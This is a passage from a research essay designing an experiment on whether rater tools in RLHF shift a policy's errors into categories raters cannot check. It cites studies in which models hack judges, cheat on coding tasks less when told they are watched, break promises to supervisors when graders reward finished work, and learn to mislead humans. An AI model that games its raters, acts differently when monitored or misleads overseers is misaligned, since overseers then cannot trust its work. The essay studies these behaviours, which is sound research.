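A sham-tool arm would give raters tools that take time and attention but provide no useful evidence. These might be a button that takes as long as running the code but reports only the number of lines, or a search box that returns general pages about calendars. Comparing this arm with the no-tool arm would show the effect of the extra time and attention, and comparing the real-tool arms with this arm would show what the evidence adds.

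*Quality Without Usefulness* (2026) describes a three-way comparison of this kind with AI judges. The judges were right 45.0% of the time with no explanation, 47.9% with a real one and 45.8% with a placebo. These differences were small enough to be due to chance, but without the placebo, researchers would have had to attribute any gain entirely to what the explanations said.

Raters notice when a tool is useless and stop opening it, so the two groups no longer spend equal time. The interface could enforce a minimum time for all raters. Telling them beforehand that some tools may not help would avoid deception but would make everyone more skeptical. Giving every tool its own sham would nearly double the number of arms, so a single sham is the more likely compromise.

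### Starting with AI raters

AI raters cost little enough that researchers could run the whole design with them first. Yue and Vance ran something close to one tool arm and one no-tool arm. In the first, their judge, a Qwen model, saw the correct answer beside the one it was grading, as if a search always found the right page. In the second, it graded unaided. They tested models on questions about well-known people and places, giving 100 points for a right answer, 50 for "I don't know" and 0 for a wrong one. The Llama model scored 80.7 before training, 81.7 after training with the unaided judge and 85.9 after training with the judge that saw the correct answers. The unaided judge, at its default setting, accepted so many wrong answers that the model learned to answer every question.

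A judge with better evidence may also reject more answers, and strictness alone can change a policy. Yue and Vance controlled for this by adding random rejections to a grader that knew the right answers, until its models said "I don't know" as often as those trained by strict judges. Llama then refused to answer on 50% of the former capitals it had known, compared with 89–98% under the judges, so strictness explained only part of the loss. The same control would work here if the experiment randomly reversed approvals from raters without the tool until they approved as few answers as the tool group.

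Giving an AI rater a tool may not improve its judgment. *Incentivizing Agentic Reasoning in LLM Judges via Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning* found that adding code execution to Qwen-3 judges changed their accuracy by less than 1%, or made it worse, until the judges were trained to use it. Before the researchers train any policies, they would need to confirm that the tool helps raters detect more errors.

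The audit should not depend on another AI model alone. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), policies trained with weaker reasoning judges scored well with a stronger "gold-standard" judge by learning to write adversarial outputs. Yue and Vance used an AI audit, but they also had crowdworkers label 200 of its items, and the audit agreed with the crowdworkers on 93% of the items the crowdworkers settled. A first stage with AI raters would show that the procedure can detect migration, but not how much migration to expect with human raters, who miss different errors.

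### Telling the policy what its rater can check

In the designs so far, nobody tells the policy anything about its raters. In another version, each training prompt opens with a true sentence, such as "Your rater can run code but cannot search the web". After training, the researchers give the policy new prompts in which the sentence is flipped: "Your rater can search the web but cannot run code". For each class of error, they calculate:

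check gap = error rate when told the rater cannot check − error rate when told the rater can

A gap near zero means the policy's accuracy doesn't depend on what it has been told about its rater, while a large gap means the policy is more careful where it expects a check. Whether the policy adjusts in this way is a separate question from whether errors migrate, because errors could migrate even if the policy represents nothing about its raters. It is also easier to answer, because both error rates come from the same policy, so differences between training runs largely cancel out.

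Both sentences use the same words, so mentioning code can't by itself produce a gap. *AI Knows When It's Being Watched* (2026) took the same precaution by repeating the vocabulary of monitoring, in negated form, in the instructions to models in its unmonitored condition.

If the sentence varies during training to match each rater's tool, and the reward model can read it too, a single policy can learn different behavior for each tool, which solves the blending problem. But training then directly teaches the policy to behave differently after different sentences, so a gap is almost guaranteed. If every prompt in an arm carries the same sentence, training doesn't reward the policy for responding to it, so a gap would have to come from the policy's own understanding of what a rater with those tools would miss.

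Such sentences can affect even models that have not been trained on them. In *Truthgate* (Ghosh, 2026), Claude Sonnet 5.5 cheated on 22 of 60 impossible coding tasks, but on only 8 when one line announced that an AI reviewer would read the session. None of the four cheats that remained in a later test moved to a channel falsely described as unrecorded.

The closest existing experiment changed a model's beliefs without putting any statement in the prompt. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), a study from Apollo Research and OpenAI, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues trained two copies of a model on synthetic documents such as memos, news articles and academic papers. One copy's documents described a world in which the automated grader rewards list comprehensions, a compact way of building lists in Python, while users prefer ordinary loops. The other copy's documents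 described the reverse. Each set had about 9,200 documents, none of which showed a model acting on this information. The *grader gap* was the difference between the two copies in how often they wrote comprehensions.

The documents give two parties opposing preferences because a single party's preference had proved ambiguous. In early tests, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that EU law favored comprehensions, concluded that the leadership must agree, and adopted them. The check gap is ambiguous in a similar way, since a policy told that its rater can run code might conclude that the user cares mostly about code. Adding the same line to both versions, saying that the user needs every part to be right, would make that conclusion less likely.

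Højmark and colleagues applied their method to four checkpoints from a training run of OpenAI's o3 that had no safety training. Averaged over 14 coding tests, the model sided more with the grader as training went on, while comparisons between the other parties changed little. They also tested honesty with a task in which the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a tool that it needed to finish the job. The late checkpoint broke its promise 87% of the time after reading that the grader rewards finished tasks and the leadership wants honesty, and 9% of the time after reading the opposite. For an early checkpoint, the figures were 40% and 24%. The trend comes from a single training run, and mostly from short programming tasks.

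Their documents were about what the grader rewards, whereas the flipped sentence is about what the rater can see. A model can easily switch from loops to comprehensions. But if it doesn't know the year of Britain's calendar change, the chance that a rater will look it up won't help it give the right one, although it can hedge. The flipped sentence is therefore more likely to change how often the policy bluffs than how much it knows.

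The study also gives a reason to distrust flipped sentences. When Højmark and colleagues simply stated the grader's preference in the prompt, both the early and the late checkpoint tended to follow it. But the gap did not grow consistently over training, as it had with the documents, and they suspect that the later checkpoint's reasoning about being tested distorted the results. For GPT-5.5, adding one line to the prompt turned gaps of +19 and +40 points into −9 and −5. A sentence that was present and true throughout training should make a model less suspicious than a new and implausible one, but it's still a visible cue. Researchers could check the result by training copies of each finished policy on documents in which graders test code but never dates, or dates but never code. This would take two more training runs per policy. Højmark and colleagues also needed many attempts to find documents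 that worked, so finding no gap would be only weak evidence that none exists.

### What to fix in advance

Three tool arms and four classes of error give twelve comparisons with the no-tool arm. If no tool had any effect and the comparisons were independent, there would be a 46% chance that at least one was significant at the usual 5% level. The researchers therefore need to register their choices before they see any results.

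The researchers should first define the error classes, including a rule for errors that fit two. For example, one coding error in *HalluHard* is an instruction to install a package that doesn't exist. Raters can catch it by running the command or by searching for the package, so moving such errors from one class to the other after the audit could make migration appear or disappear in the results. A pilot should also measure how often each group of raters catches each class, so that the researchers can predict which classes errors will migrate to. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) provides a model. Before its preregistered comparison of training on flawed and repaired code tests, it collected solutions that passed the flawed tests but failed the stricter ones, which showed where training could go wrong.

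The next step is to choose the contrasts (which arms to compare on which errors). For each tool, the plan should name one comparison for the errors the tool exposes (the own effect) and one for the errors it doesn't (the cross effect). It should also state which result would count as migration and treat all other comparisons as exploratory.

The plan should set the number of rating rounds and training steps, and require an audit of the last checkpoint in every arm. Accuracy can rise and then fall, as it did in one of the simulations by Moya and colleagues, so someone free to pick the checkpoint could report either result. A choice made in advance can still be a poor one. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, registered a threshold at which a policy would count as fooling its judge, then found that it lay just above the level where policies facing the strongest judge plateaued.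 Wang added a lower threshold and disclosed that it came later. The main finding holds under both.

Finally, the plan needs a rule for runs that collapse. In one of Yue and Vance's settings, four of six runs ended with a model that answered "I don't know" to everything. Such a model makes no factual errors, so in a search arm the tool would appear to have eliminated them. The audit should therefore count correct answers as well as errors, and the plan should state that collapsed runs stay in the main analysis.

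## What raters catch with each tool

The experiment can work only if the tools change which errors raters catch. If raters with a search engine approve as many false dates as raters without one, the two groups' reward models will learn much the same thing, and the researchers will have paid to train policies that differ only by chance. The researchers can check this before training anything by giving raters answers with known errors.

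### Planting known errors

The researchers begin with answers that experts have checked and found correct. They copy each answer and put one error into the copy, such as a wrong year, a function without the 400-year rule, or a citation to an article on another subject. Raters judge the originals and the altered copies mixed in with their ordinary work, so they don't know which answers are tests. Every group judges the same set, and the researchers count how often each group rejects the altered copies. The result is a table of detection rates, filled here with invented numbers:

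| Raters' tool | Failing code caught | False facts caught | Unsupported citations caught | False claims of testing caught | Correct answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15% | 20% | 5% | 5% | 10% |
| Code execution | 65% | 15% | 5% | 5% | 10% |
| Web search | 20% | 55% | 15% | 5% | 20% |
| Citation lookup | 15% | 30% | 60% | 5% | 10% |

Each tool lifts detection of its own error class above one third, the level at which bluffing stopped increasing reward in the earlier example. None of the tools exposes false claims of testing, so their detection rate stays at 5%. Raters with code execution catch slightly fewer false facts than raters with no tool, which could happen if running the code leaves them less time to read the history. The earlier examples assumed that a tool doesn't change the other detection rates. If a tool lowers detection of false facts, factual bluffs earn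 more reward than before, and the pressure toward migration grows.

The last column is there because a rater can catch more errors simply by rejecting more answers. Raters who distrusted every date would have a high detection rate, but the policy would learn that correct dates are risky too.

With 400 judgments in a cell, a measured rate of one third would be accurate to within about five percentage points if the judgments were independent. The true margin is wider because each rater makes many of the judgments, so one careless rater can shift the rate.

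Raters in RLHF usually choose between two answers, and someone who misses an error may still pick the better answer by luck. In *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Findeis, Weers and colleagues (2025) tested how well people notice errors in long factual answers. They had a small OpenAI model write two answers to each question, inserted factual errors into one of them by hand, and asked three people to compare each pair. On average, people called 18% of the pairs a tie and chose the answer without the planted errors in 77% of the rest, so they were right on 63% of all pairs and wrong on 19%. If those who missed the errors were equally likely to choose either answer, people detected the errors in about 44% of pairs, the difference between those two figures.

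That assumption fails when the two answers differ in style. For a second set of pairs, Findeis and colleagues matched existing correct programs with wrong ones written by GPT-4. AI raters without tools chose the wrong program more often than the right one, possibly because they favor code that resembles their own. An altered copy should therefore differ from its original only in the error.

Planted errors may also be easier to catch than a trained policy's own errors, which have already gotten past its raters. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, a trained model's wrong programs misled even raters who could run code. The pilot's table describes raters at the start, so the researchers would have to update it in later rounds with errors that experts find in the policies' own answers.

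### Web search

The most detailed measurements come from Jain and colleagues, whose AI fact-checking assistant could show raters different parts of its work. They took 1,918 sentences from answers by Google's Gemini, had three trained fact-checkers label each one accurate or inaccurate, and kept the majority label. Unaided crowdworkers matched these labels 75.1% of the time, and the assistant matched them 87.7% of the time. The researchers then focused on the 280 sentences where the assistant was least confident. It was right on only 60.5% of these, so people had room to do better.

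Ten separate groups, averaging 72 people each, rated the hard sentences. One group worked without the assistant, and the other nine each saw a different version of its output. Raters in all ten groups could look things up online, so the unassisted group was closer to the proposed experiment's search arm than to its no-tool arm. The study therefore measured what raters gain when the searching is done for them.

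Raters gained little from search results alone. The unaided group was right 67.3% of the time according to the paper's statistical appendix, or 69.3% according to its main chart. Raters who saw the assistant's search results were right 68.7% of the time, a difference well within chance, and they spent longer on each sentence than any other group. Raters who saw the results plus short verbatim quotes that the assistant had selected as relevant were right 73.3% of the time. That gain was statistically significant (p = 0.023), but it was one of nine comparisons with the unaided group and would not remain significant after a strict correction for multiple comparisons.

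Showing raters the assistant's reasoning and verdicts had two effects that canceled out. When the assistant was right, raters who saw everything but its confidence score were right 86% of the time, compared with 71% for unaided raters. When it was wrong, over-reliance on it cut the aided raters' odds of a correct rating by about half.

In a later round, after practice, unaided raters from the same pool scored 82.7% on the full set, up from 75.1%, and 74.1% on the hard sentences. The quotes no longer helped, and raters who saw the assistant's full output, including its confidence, did worse than unaided ones, at 70.0%. Raters in the proposed experiment would work for weeks, so a difference between the search and no-tool groups could shrink as both improved.

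All these figures count true and false sentences together. A rise from 67% to 73% could mean that raters caught more false sentences or that they rejected fewer true ones, and only the first would discourage bluffing. Testing raters on sentences with planted errors and on the untouched originals measures the two effects separately.

Searching can also lead people to accept more false claims. *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity* (Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues, 2023) reports five experiments in which people in the United States judged whether popular news articles were true. Professional fact-checkers rated the same articles. In the first experiment, the researchers encouraged a randomly chosen group to search online before deciding. This group was 5.7 percentage points (19%) more likely to call a false article true, which implies a rise from about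 30% to 36%. In the second, people judged articles before and after searching. When the article was false, 17.6% of those who had correctly called it false switched to "true", while only 5.8% of those who had wrongly called it true switched to "false".

In the fifth experiment of *Do Your Own Research*, an earlier version of the paper by Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues, a browser extension recorded people's Google results. When people pasted in the article's own headline or web address, 77% of searches returned at least one unreliable news site in the top ten results, compared with 21% of other searches. People whose results included unreliable sites were more likely than the control group to believe the false article, while people who saw only very reliable sites were not. This comparison of beliefs isn't randomized, because the results depend on what each person typed.

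Aslett and colleagues also found that searching raised belief in true articles from low-quality outlets. Part of the effect of searching was therefore to make people more willing to answer "true", which would appear in the table of detection rates as fewer errors caught and fewer correct answers rejected.

The Jain and Aslett studies randomized different things, so their results don't contradict each other. Everyone in Jain's study could search, and the groups differed in what the assistant gave them. Aslett's groups differed in whether the researchers told or required them to search, which is closer to the contrast between the search arm and the no-tool arm. So the evidence that best matches the experiment is unfavorable to search, but it comes from an unusual kind of claim. Most of the articles were two or three days old, and low-quality outlets often copy one another's stories, so a search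 could return the same falsehood from several sites. But the effect was about as large for the same articles three to six months later.

A model's wrong date for Britain's calendar switch probably has no such network of pages supporting it. But a model can also pick up false claims that many web pages repeat, and a search would then seem to confirm them. The planted facts should include both kinds of error, in roughly the proportions the starting policy produces.

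Searching doesn't always raise belief in falsehoods. In *COVID-19 misinformation on YouTube*, 104 people watched misleading videos and rated their content as less credible after searching the internet than before. The average rating fell from 2.2 to 1.9.

Raters may also treat a fruitless search as support for the answer. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) gave 106 freelancers 48 two-choice questions on contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, a constructed language. Participants first estimated the probability of each option, revised the estimate after seeing GPT-4's answer, and then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online. GPT-4 was right on 75% of the questions, and participants knew it was usually but not always right.

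After their research, people were more confident in GPT-4's answers, even the wrong ones, though their confidence rose less for wrong answers than for right ones. Their final accuracy was 73–74%, which they could have matched by accepting every answer GPT-4 gave. Many explained that they had found nothing to contradict GPT-4's answer. Half the participants also received research questions written by GPT-4, which did not help overall. When GPT-4's answer was wrong, experts judged that only 39% of its research questions would have pointed a non-expert toward the right one.

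These questions were far harder than most dates. Recchia and colleagues also showed people a single answer, whereas RLHF raters see two, and a disagreement between them can show raters where to look. If answer A has 1782 and answer B has 1752, a rater has a reason to search for that date. If both had 1782, most raters would probably never check it. Some of the planted pairs should contain the same error in both answers, and raters should have a way to report it, because choosing between the answers wouldn't record it.

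### Code execution

People are poor at telling whether code works by reading it. In *SCCGBench*, Wang, Fan and colleagues (2026) had two annotators look at 100 model-written programs that request data from web services, such as a weather report, and judge whether each could run successfully. Their judgments matched the automated result for only 55% of the programs. Cohen's kappa was 0.05, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The two annotators agreed closely with each other, so the errors came from the programs' misleading appearance rather than from carelessness.

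The annotators did much better on narrow questions. When they judged whether a program contacted the right service, used the right address within it and made the right type of request, kappa was between 0.86 and 1. This suggests that a no-tool group would catch more code errors if the rating form asked about specific parts of the program. Any such questions would have to be the same in every arm.

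These results show how badly raters can do when they can't run code, but not how much a Run button would help. The benchmark's main test ran each program against a simulated network and compared its request with the correct one, so a program could fail the test without crashing. When the researchers sent nine such failing requests to real services, five got a success response because they had reached a working but wrong address. A rater who ran those programs would have seen them appear to succeed.

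BIGCODEARENA, the best-known platform that lets raters run code, can't show how many people would have voted differently without running it. Zhuo and colleagues let every voter run the code and dropped conversations in which no code ran, so the remaining 4,731 votes include no randomly chosen group that judged from the code alone.

They did compare AI judges with and without execution output, but they scored the judges by agreement with human votes, not by whether the code was correct. The gains varied by task. For Claude Sonnet 4, agreement rose from 55.0% to 71.8% on diagrams, but only from 52.0% to 57.9% on problem solving. One likely reason is that a broken diagram is obvious in a screenshot, while a wrong number from an algorithm like the one in answer A looks like any other number.

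A small study shows that programmers can miss errors in AI-written code even when they can run it. In *Validating AI-Generated Code with Live Programming*, Ferdowsi, Huang and colleagues (2023) gave 17 people an editor that offered AI-written solutions. For eight of them, the editor continuously displayed the value of each variable as the program ran. The other nine had to press Run and read the output. One task was to find the most common pair of letters in a string, settling ties alphabetically, and all five solutions the editor offered were wrong. The other task used a data-analysis library, and two of the five solutions were right.

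All six failures to judge the code properly came from the group with the Run button. Three people submitted wrong code for the letter task, and three ran out of time on the data task while still checking. The difference between the groups was not statistically significant on either task (p = 0.206 for each). With groups this small, even if none of the eight people in the other group failed a task, at least five of the nine with the button would have had to fail it for the difference to reach the 5% level.

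The three people who accepted wrong code made mistakes that raters could easily repeat. One never ran it. The other two ran a single solution on the example provided and didn't notice that two letter pairs were tied. One of these two also wrongly believed a code comment that ties were settled alphabetically.

Raters who have a tool can therefore still miss errors, and how often they do can decide whether training still favors bluffing. Suppose that the earlier 70% detection rate holds only when raters run the code on a revealing input, and that it is 10% otherwise. For the group's overall detection rate to pass the one-third threshold, about 39% of judgments would have to include such a test. The pilot could show whether suggesting a few inputs to raters, such as 1900 and 2000 for the leap-year function, raises the overall detection rate enough.

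### Citation lookup

Most of the evidence on citations concerns how raters behave when they can open a source but nobody asks them to. For *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) collected more than 12,000 votes from people who asked a question, read answers from two anonymous models that could search the web, and chose the one they preferred. They fitted a version of the Bradley–Terry formula that included features of the answers, and found that longer answers and answers with more citations won more often.

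They also had a language model check, in about 800 conversations, whether each cited page supported the claim next to it. On the study's normalized scale, one more unit of supporting citations went with 33% higher odds of winning (coefficient 0.285), and one more unit of irrelevant citations went with 31% higher odds (coefficient 0.273). If voters had regularly opened the links and cared what they found, irrelevant citations should have counted for less.

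These are correlations, as Miroyan and colleagues stress. Answers with many citations may be more thorough, and voters could be rewarding thoroughness instead. The voters were ordinary users judging answers to their own questions, not paid raters instructed to check them. Even so, the pattern fits the earlier finding that Anthropic's crowdworkers often preferred replies with broken links.

If raters in the no-tool arm also favor answers with references, the policy will learn to add references whether or not they support anything. Raters would then reward unsupported citations as well as miss them. Citations are therefore a likely place for errors to move in the code-execution and search arms, provided that citation lookup does expose the unsupported ones.

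Search Arena didn't compare people who could open the sources with people who couldn't, so it provides no detection rate for the tool. In the nearest experiment, by Jain and colleagues, raters did better when they saw the relevant sentences quoted beside the claim, but not when they saw a list of search results with links and short snippets. This suggests that a lookup tool should open the cited source at the relevant passage. In Jain's study, an assistant trained to check facts chose the passage. If the policy chose it, as the model did in *WebGPT*, training would reward passages that look convincing to raters. A neutral option is plain text search within the source, which leaves the choice to the rater but takes longer.

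### AI raters

Tools can greatly improve AI raters, but not on every task. Findeis and colleagues built a system that decided whether an answer needed fact-checking, code execution or a math check. It then ran the chosen tools and gave their output to a language model, which picked the better answer. On their hardest test, 310 pairs of solutions to competition programming problems, GPT-3.5-Turbo picked the correct program 31% of the time without tools and 71% with them. A more elaborate judge based on GPT-4o improved from 38% to 72%.

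Raters without tools did worse than chance, so training on their ratings would have favored wrong programs. This bias came partly from the style of GPT-4's code, so the 40-point gain from tools would be smaller if the two answers looked alike.

The gains were smaller elsewhere. On the long factual answers with planted errors, tools raised a simple GPT-4o judge from 63% to 81%. A longer prompt, which among other things told the judge to write its own answer first, raised it to 78% without tools. Adding tools to that prompt gained only two more points. So a difference between arms could depend on how well the researchers wrote the no-tool judge's prompt. On hard math problems, the best judge without tools beat every version with them. On simple coding tasks, where GPT-4-style judges already scored above 97%, tools lowered accuracy by up to nine points.

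Findeis and colleagues also read 30 cases in which the system had chosen wrongly. In nine, it had picked the wrong tool, for instance by checking the facts in an answer when the question was whether the model should have refused. In 18, the judge was wrong both with and without tools.

Their system also mixes evidence with verdicts. For code, a second model wrote and ran the tests and drew a conclusion, and the judge saw only that conclusion. For facts, a model decided whether the search results supported each claim. By the distinction used earlier, this is partly AI assistance, so the jump from 31% to 71% doesn't show how the judge would have done with only a program's raw output. In a simulated version of the experiment, the tool should return what a human rater would see: the program's output, the search results or the text of the cited page. The researchers would then plant the same errors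 for the AI raters as for people.

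## What counts as errors moving

Whether the experiment appears to show migration depends on how the researchers count errors in the gold audit and which arms they compare.

### Errors per opportunity

The researchers divide the number of errors in each class by the number of opportunities to make them. They count code errors per program, factual errors per checkable claim, and citation errors per claim with a source attached.

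Counting the answers that contain an error would be simpler, but that count depends on how much the policy writes. If one policy makes three factual claims per answer and gets 10% of them wrong, about 27% of its answers contain a false claim. If another makes six and gets only 5% wrong, the share is still about 26%. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports that, on conversations users had flagged for factual errors, GPT-5.5's individual claims were 23% more likely to be correct than GPT-5.4's. Its responses contained an error only 3% less often, because it made more claims in each.

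A policy can also become more accurate by making fewer claims. In *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025), training made the individual claims in long answers more accurate but also fewer. The audit can avoid most of this problem with prompts that ask for exactly one program, one date and one source. Auditors then check the same three items in every answer, in every arm, and mark each as right, wrong, hedged or missing.

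Each class of error needs its own figure, because the total can improve while one class gets worse. *MedAgent-R1* (2026) reports on a medical model whose training rewarded only the outcome. The model's overall score rose from 3.42 to 3.65, although its score for factual support fell by 0.43, while correctness rose by 0.60.

These figures have to come from the audit, because the training record can't supply them. Moya and colleagues extend their proof about the record to cases where the developer knows that some accepted answers are wrong. The record still doesn't show which ones, and a method that uses only the record could misjudge any given accepted answer at least half the time.

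The audit figures also need a baseline. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) trained a small model against AI judges that sometimes accepted empty answers, such as a lone bracket. They counted an answer as exploitation only if a hidden checker marked it wrong and the judge accepted it. They measured how much exploitation rose from the start of training, so that the judge's initial mistakes did not count.

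The baseline in the rater experiment is the finished no-tool policy, because measuring change from the starting policy would mix the tool's effect with the effects of training common to every arm. Suppose the starting policy makes 30 factual errors per 100 answers, the finished no-tool policy makes 20 and the code-execution policy makes 26. The tool has then raised factual errors by 6 per 100 answers, even though training reduced them in both arms.

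### Own effect, cross effect and displacement ratio

For the code-execution arm, the three measures are:

own effect = code errors with code execution − code errors with no tool

cross effect = factual errors with code execution − factual errors with no tool

displacement ratio = cross effect ÷ size of the own effect

Suppose the no-tool policy makes 20 code errors and 20 factual errors per 100 answers, and giving raters code execution cuts the code errors to 8. The factual errors might rise to 26, which would be migration, or stay at 20, which would be *removal*, where the errors raters can check become less common and the others don't change.

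| Policy | Code errors | Factual errors | Factual share of errors | Own effect | Cross effect | Displacement ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tool | 20 | 20 | 50% | – | – | – |
| Code execution, migration | 8 | 26 | 76% | −12 | +6 | 0.5 |
| Code execution, removal | 8 | 20 | 71% | −12 | 0 | 0 |

The factual share of errors is a poor guide to whether errors have moved. It rises from 50% to 71% under removal, even though the policy gets no more dates wrong than before, and migration adds only another five points. The cross effect distinguishes removal from migration directly.

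A displacement ratio of 0.5 means one new factual error appeared for every two code errors that went away. At 1, the total number of errors hasn't changed, and above 1 it has grown. A negative ratio means factual errors fell too. In the three-option example, code bluffs fell by 38 percentage points and factual bluffs rose by 28, a ratio of 0.74.

The ratio gives a false date and a broken program equal weight. For the tool to do net harm, a factual error would have to be more harmful than a code error by a factor greater than 1 divided by the ratio. At a ratio of 0.5, it would have to be more than twice as harmful.

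Crime researchers use a similar measure to see whether crime moves elsewhere when police concentrate on one area. *Measuring the Geographical Displacement and Diffusion of Benefit Effects* (Bowers and Johnson, 2003) introduced it as the weighted displacement quotient. Wheeler (2018) said that confidence intervals for the quotient weren't possible and proposed a difference instead, in *A simple weighted displacement difference test to evaluate place based crime interventions*.

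The displacement ratio is also unreliable when the own effect is small. A cross effect of +6 gives a ratio of 0.5 when the own effect is −12 but 6 when it is −1. The ratio is also 6 when the own effect is +1, which means the tool didn't reduce code errors. The researchers should therefore base their test on the cross effect and report the ratio only if the own effect is clearly negative. The sum of the two effects, which is −6 under migration and −12 under removal, remains reliable when the own effect is small.

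A full audit would produce a cross effect for each class of error that the tool can't check, including citation errors and false claims of testing. The main test should add these effects together, because errors might spread thinly, with two more per 100 answers in each class. The researchers should still report each effect, since a rise of 6 in factual errors and a fall of 6 in citation errors would add up to zero.

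### Why two tool arms are not enough

It might seem that a code-execution arm and a search arm could serve as each other's comparison. Suppose the search arm is the mirror image of the code-execution arm. It makes 8 factual errors, with 26 code errors under migration or 20 under removal. The *crossover* measures how far each policy does worse at what its own raters couldn't check:

crossover = (code errors with search − code errors with code execution) + (factual errors with code execution − factual errors with search)

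Under migration this is 18 + 18 = 36, and under removal it is 12 + 12 = 24. Both are large and would look like errors moving to places the raters weren't checking.

The size of the crossover can't settle the question either, because nobody knows beforehand how well the tools work. In the table below, the no-tool policy always makes 20 errors of each kind, and three different outcomes produce the same crossover:

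| Outcome | Code-execution arm (code, factual) | Search arm (code, factual) | Crossover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removal | 8, 20 | 20, 8 | 24 |
| Migration with weaker tools | 12, 24 | 24, 12 | 24 |
| Improvement everywhere | 4, 16 | 16, 4 | 24 |

Without the no-tool arm, researchers could not tell whether the 24 factual errors in the second row were more or fewer than the policy would otherwise have made.

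### What each result would support

With the no-tool arm at 20 and 20, the main patterns look like this:

| Pattern | Own effect | Cross effect | Example (code, factual) | What it supports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Migration | Negative | Positive | 8, 26 | The tool reduces the errors it exposes and increases others |
| Removal | Negative | None | 8, 20 | The tool reduces the errors it exposes at no cost elsewhere |
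| Improvement everywhere | Negative | Negative | 8, 14 | Better ratings of code also make the policy more careful or capable elsewhere |
| No effect | None | None | 20, 20 | The tool did not change the ratings, or the change did not reach the policy |
| Worse everywhere | Positive | Positive | 25, 25 | The tool made the ratings worse |

Removal is hard to establish because a cross effect that isn't statistically significant may still be large. An estimate of +2 with a 95% confidence interval from −4 to +8 is compatible with no change and also with the +6 in the example. The plan should set beforehand the largest rise that would count as negligible. The number of training runs then determines whether the interval can be narrow enough to rule out a larger rise.

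A model could improve everywhere, because training on one skill often improves others. In *Where and What to Reward?* (2026), reinforcement learning raised scores on the coding test HumanEval by 24.4 points when the training used math problems and by 25.7 when it used web questions, though almost none of either set involved programming. But chat training with a preference-based reward model raised them by 23.8. If the no-tool arm gets nearly the same general benefit as the others, that benefit cancels out of the comparison, and an improvement would show up only if the tool added something that ordinary ratings didn't.

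If the model's errors don't change, the pilot may already have shown that the tool didn't help raters. If the tool did help, the reward model may not have learned the difference, or training may have been too weak for that difference to affect the model.

Errors could rise in every class if a tool misinforms raters, as search seems to have done in some of the experiments by Aslett and colleagues. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of faulty automatic checks, includes a case in which uncorrected errors in a rule-based check damaged a model's general abilities. The model's score on ARC-Challenge, a test of school science questions, fell from 73.9 to 43.9.

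A tool might also leave code errors unchanged while factual errors rise. That wouldn't count as migration, since no code errors went away. A more likely reason for the rise is that running programs took time raters would otherwise have spent checking historical facts.

### Audited roads in Indonesia

In *Monitoring Corruption*, Olken (2007) found a pattern like migration in a randomized experiment with people. He studied 608 Indonesian villages that were about to surface dirt roads with money from a national program. He randomly chose some to be told that government auditors would certainly examine their project, while the chance for the others was about 4%. The chosen villages learned this after their budgets were fixed but before they bought any materials.

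Olken needed his own measure of theft, just as the rater experiment needs a gold audit. Engineers dug core samples from the finished roads to estimate the materials used, while surveyors asked suppliers about prices and villagers about wages. The missing money was the gap between the cost estimated from this data and what the village reported spending. The auditors never saw the engineers' results.

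Missing money averaged 27.7% of spending in villages without the promised audit and 19.2% in villages with it. The 8.5 percentage point difference is just short of significance at the 5% level (p = 0.058), but it rises to 9.1 points (p = 0.034) when smaller projects built alongside the roads are included.

The auditors inspected the accounts and the site but did not check who had worked there. A household survey found that in audited villages, relatives of village officials were 8 percentage points more likely to have had paid work on the project, and relatives of the project's head were 14 points more likely. These are large differences, since only 30% of all households had such work. The audits therefore had a negative own effect, on missing money, and a positive cross effect, on jobs for relatives. There is no displacement ratio because the two outcomes have no common unit.

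But hiring relatives is not necessarily corrupt. Officials facing an audit might want the road built well and trust their relatives to work hard. Olken reasoned that if trust were the motive, villagers with many social connections should also have been hired more often, and he found no significant sign of this. Relatives were also more likely to get the better-paid skilled jobs. Olken still calls the evidence for corruption "by no means definitive". J-PAL's *Combating Corruption in Community Development in Indonesia*, a summary from a research center that runs randomized trials, leaves out this doubt and says that village elites shifted to nepotism.

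The study also has a result close to removal. In randomly chosen villages, Olken had people invited to the meetings where officials explain their spending. Missing wages fell by 14 to 22 percentage points, depending on the analysis, while missing materials hardly changed. He tentatively suggests that the invitations brought in workers, who cared more about their own pay than about materials.

### From migration to misleading

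Suppose the experiment finds migration, so that raters who can run code end up with a policy that writes better functions and more false dates. The obvious headline would be that the policy has learned to mislead its raters. In its strongest sense, that conclusion rests on five claims:

1. The tool caused the rise in false dates.
2. Raters believe the false dates.
3. The dates got worse because raters approved false ones, and not because training neglected dates.
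4. The policy could have given a more accurate or more honest answer.
5. The policy writes the false date because of what the rater will then believe.

If errors migrate in a randomized experiment, that shows only that the tool caused the rise. How much more evidence the headline needs depends on what "mislead" means. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (Shkolnikov, 2026) cites Park and colleagues' broad definition of AI deception as the systematic creation of false beliefs in pursuit of some outcome other than the truth. This definition doesn't require the system to have beliefs or goals, so the first three claims would be enough. Deceptive inflation, which compares a policy's apparent and true performance, also assumes nothing about what the policy believes.

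Two papers use stricter definitions. *Telling FIBS* (2026) is about "knowing falsehoods", statements that the model believes to be false, which requires the fourth claim. *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies* (2025) defines deception as a deliberate attempt to create a false belief, which requires the fifth.

### Whether raters believe the false dates

A rater can notice that a date looks wrong and still prefer the answer for its code, so a preference between whole answers doesn't show which errors the rater noticed. The researchers would have to give new raters the same tool and ask them to judge each part of the trained policies' answers and say how sure they are.

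*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* found that people judged 31.3% of programs wrongly before the model's RLHF training and 45.7% after it. On questions about a story, their error rate rose from 40.8% to 48.2% with one reward model and from 42.9% to 58.5% with another. People also became more confident when they approved wrong answers.

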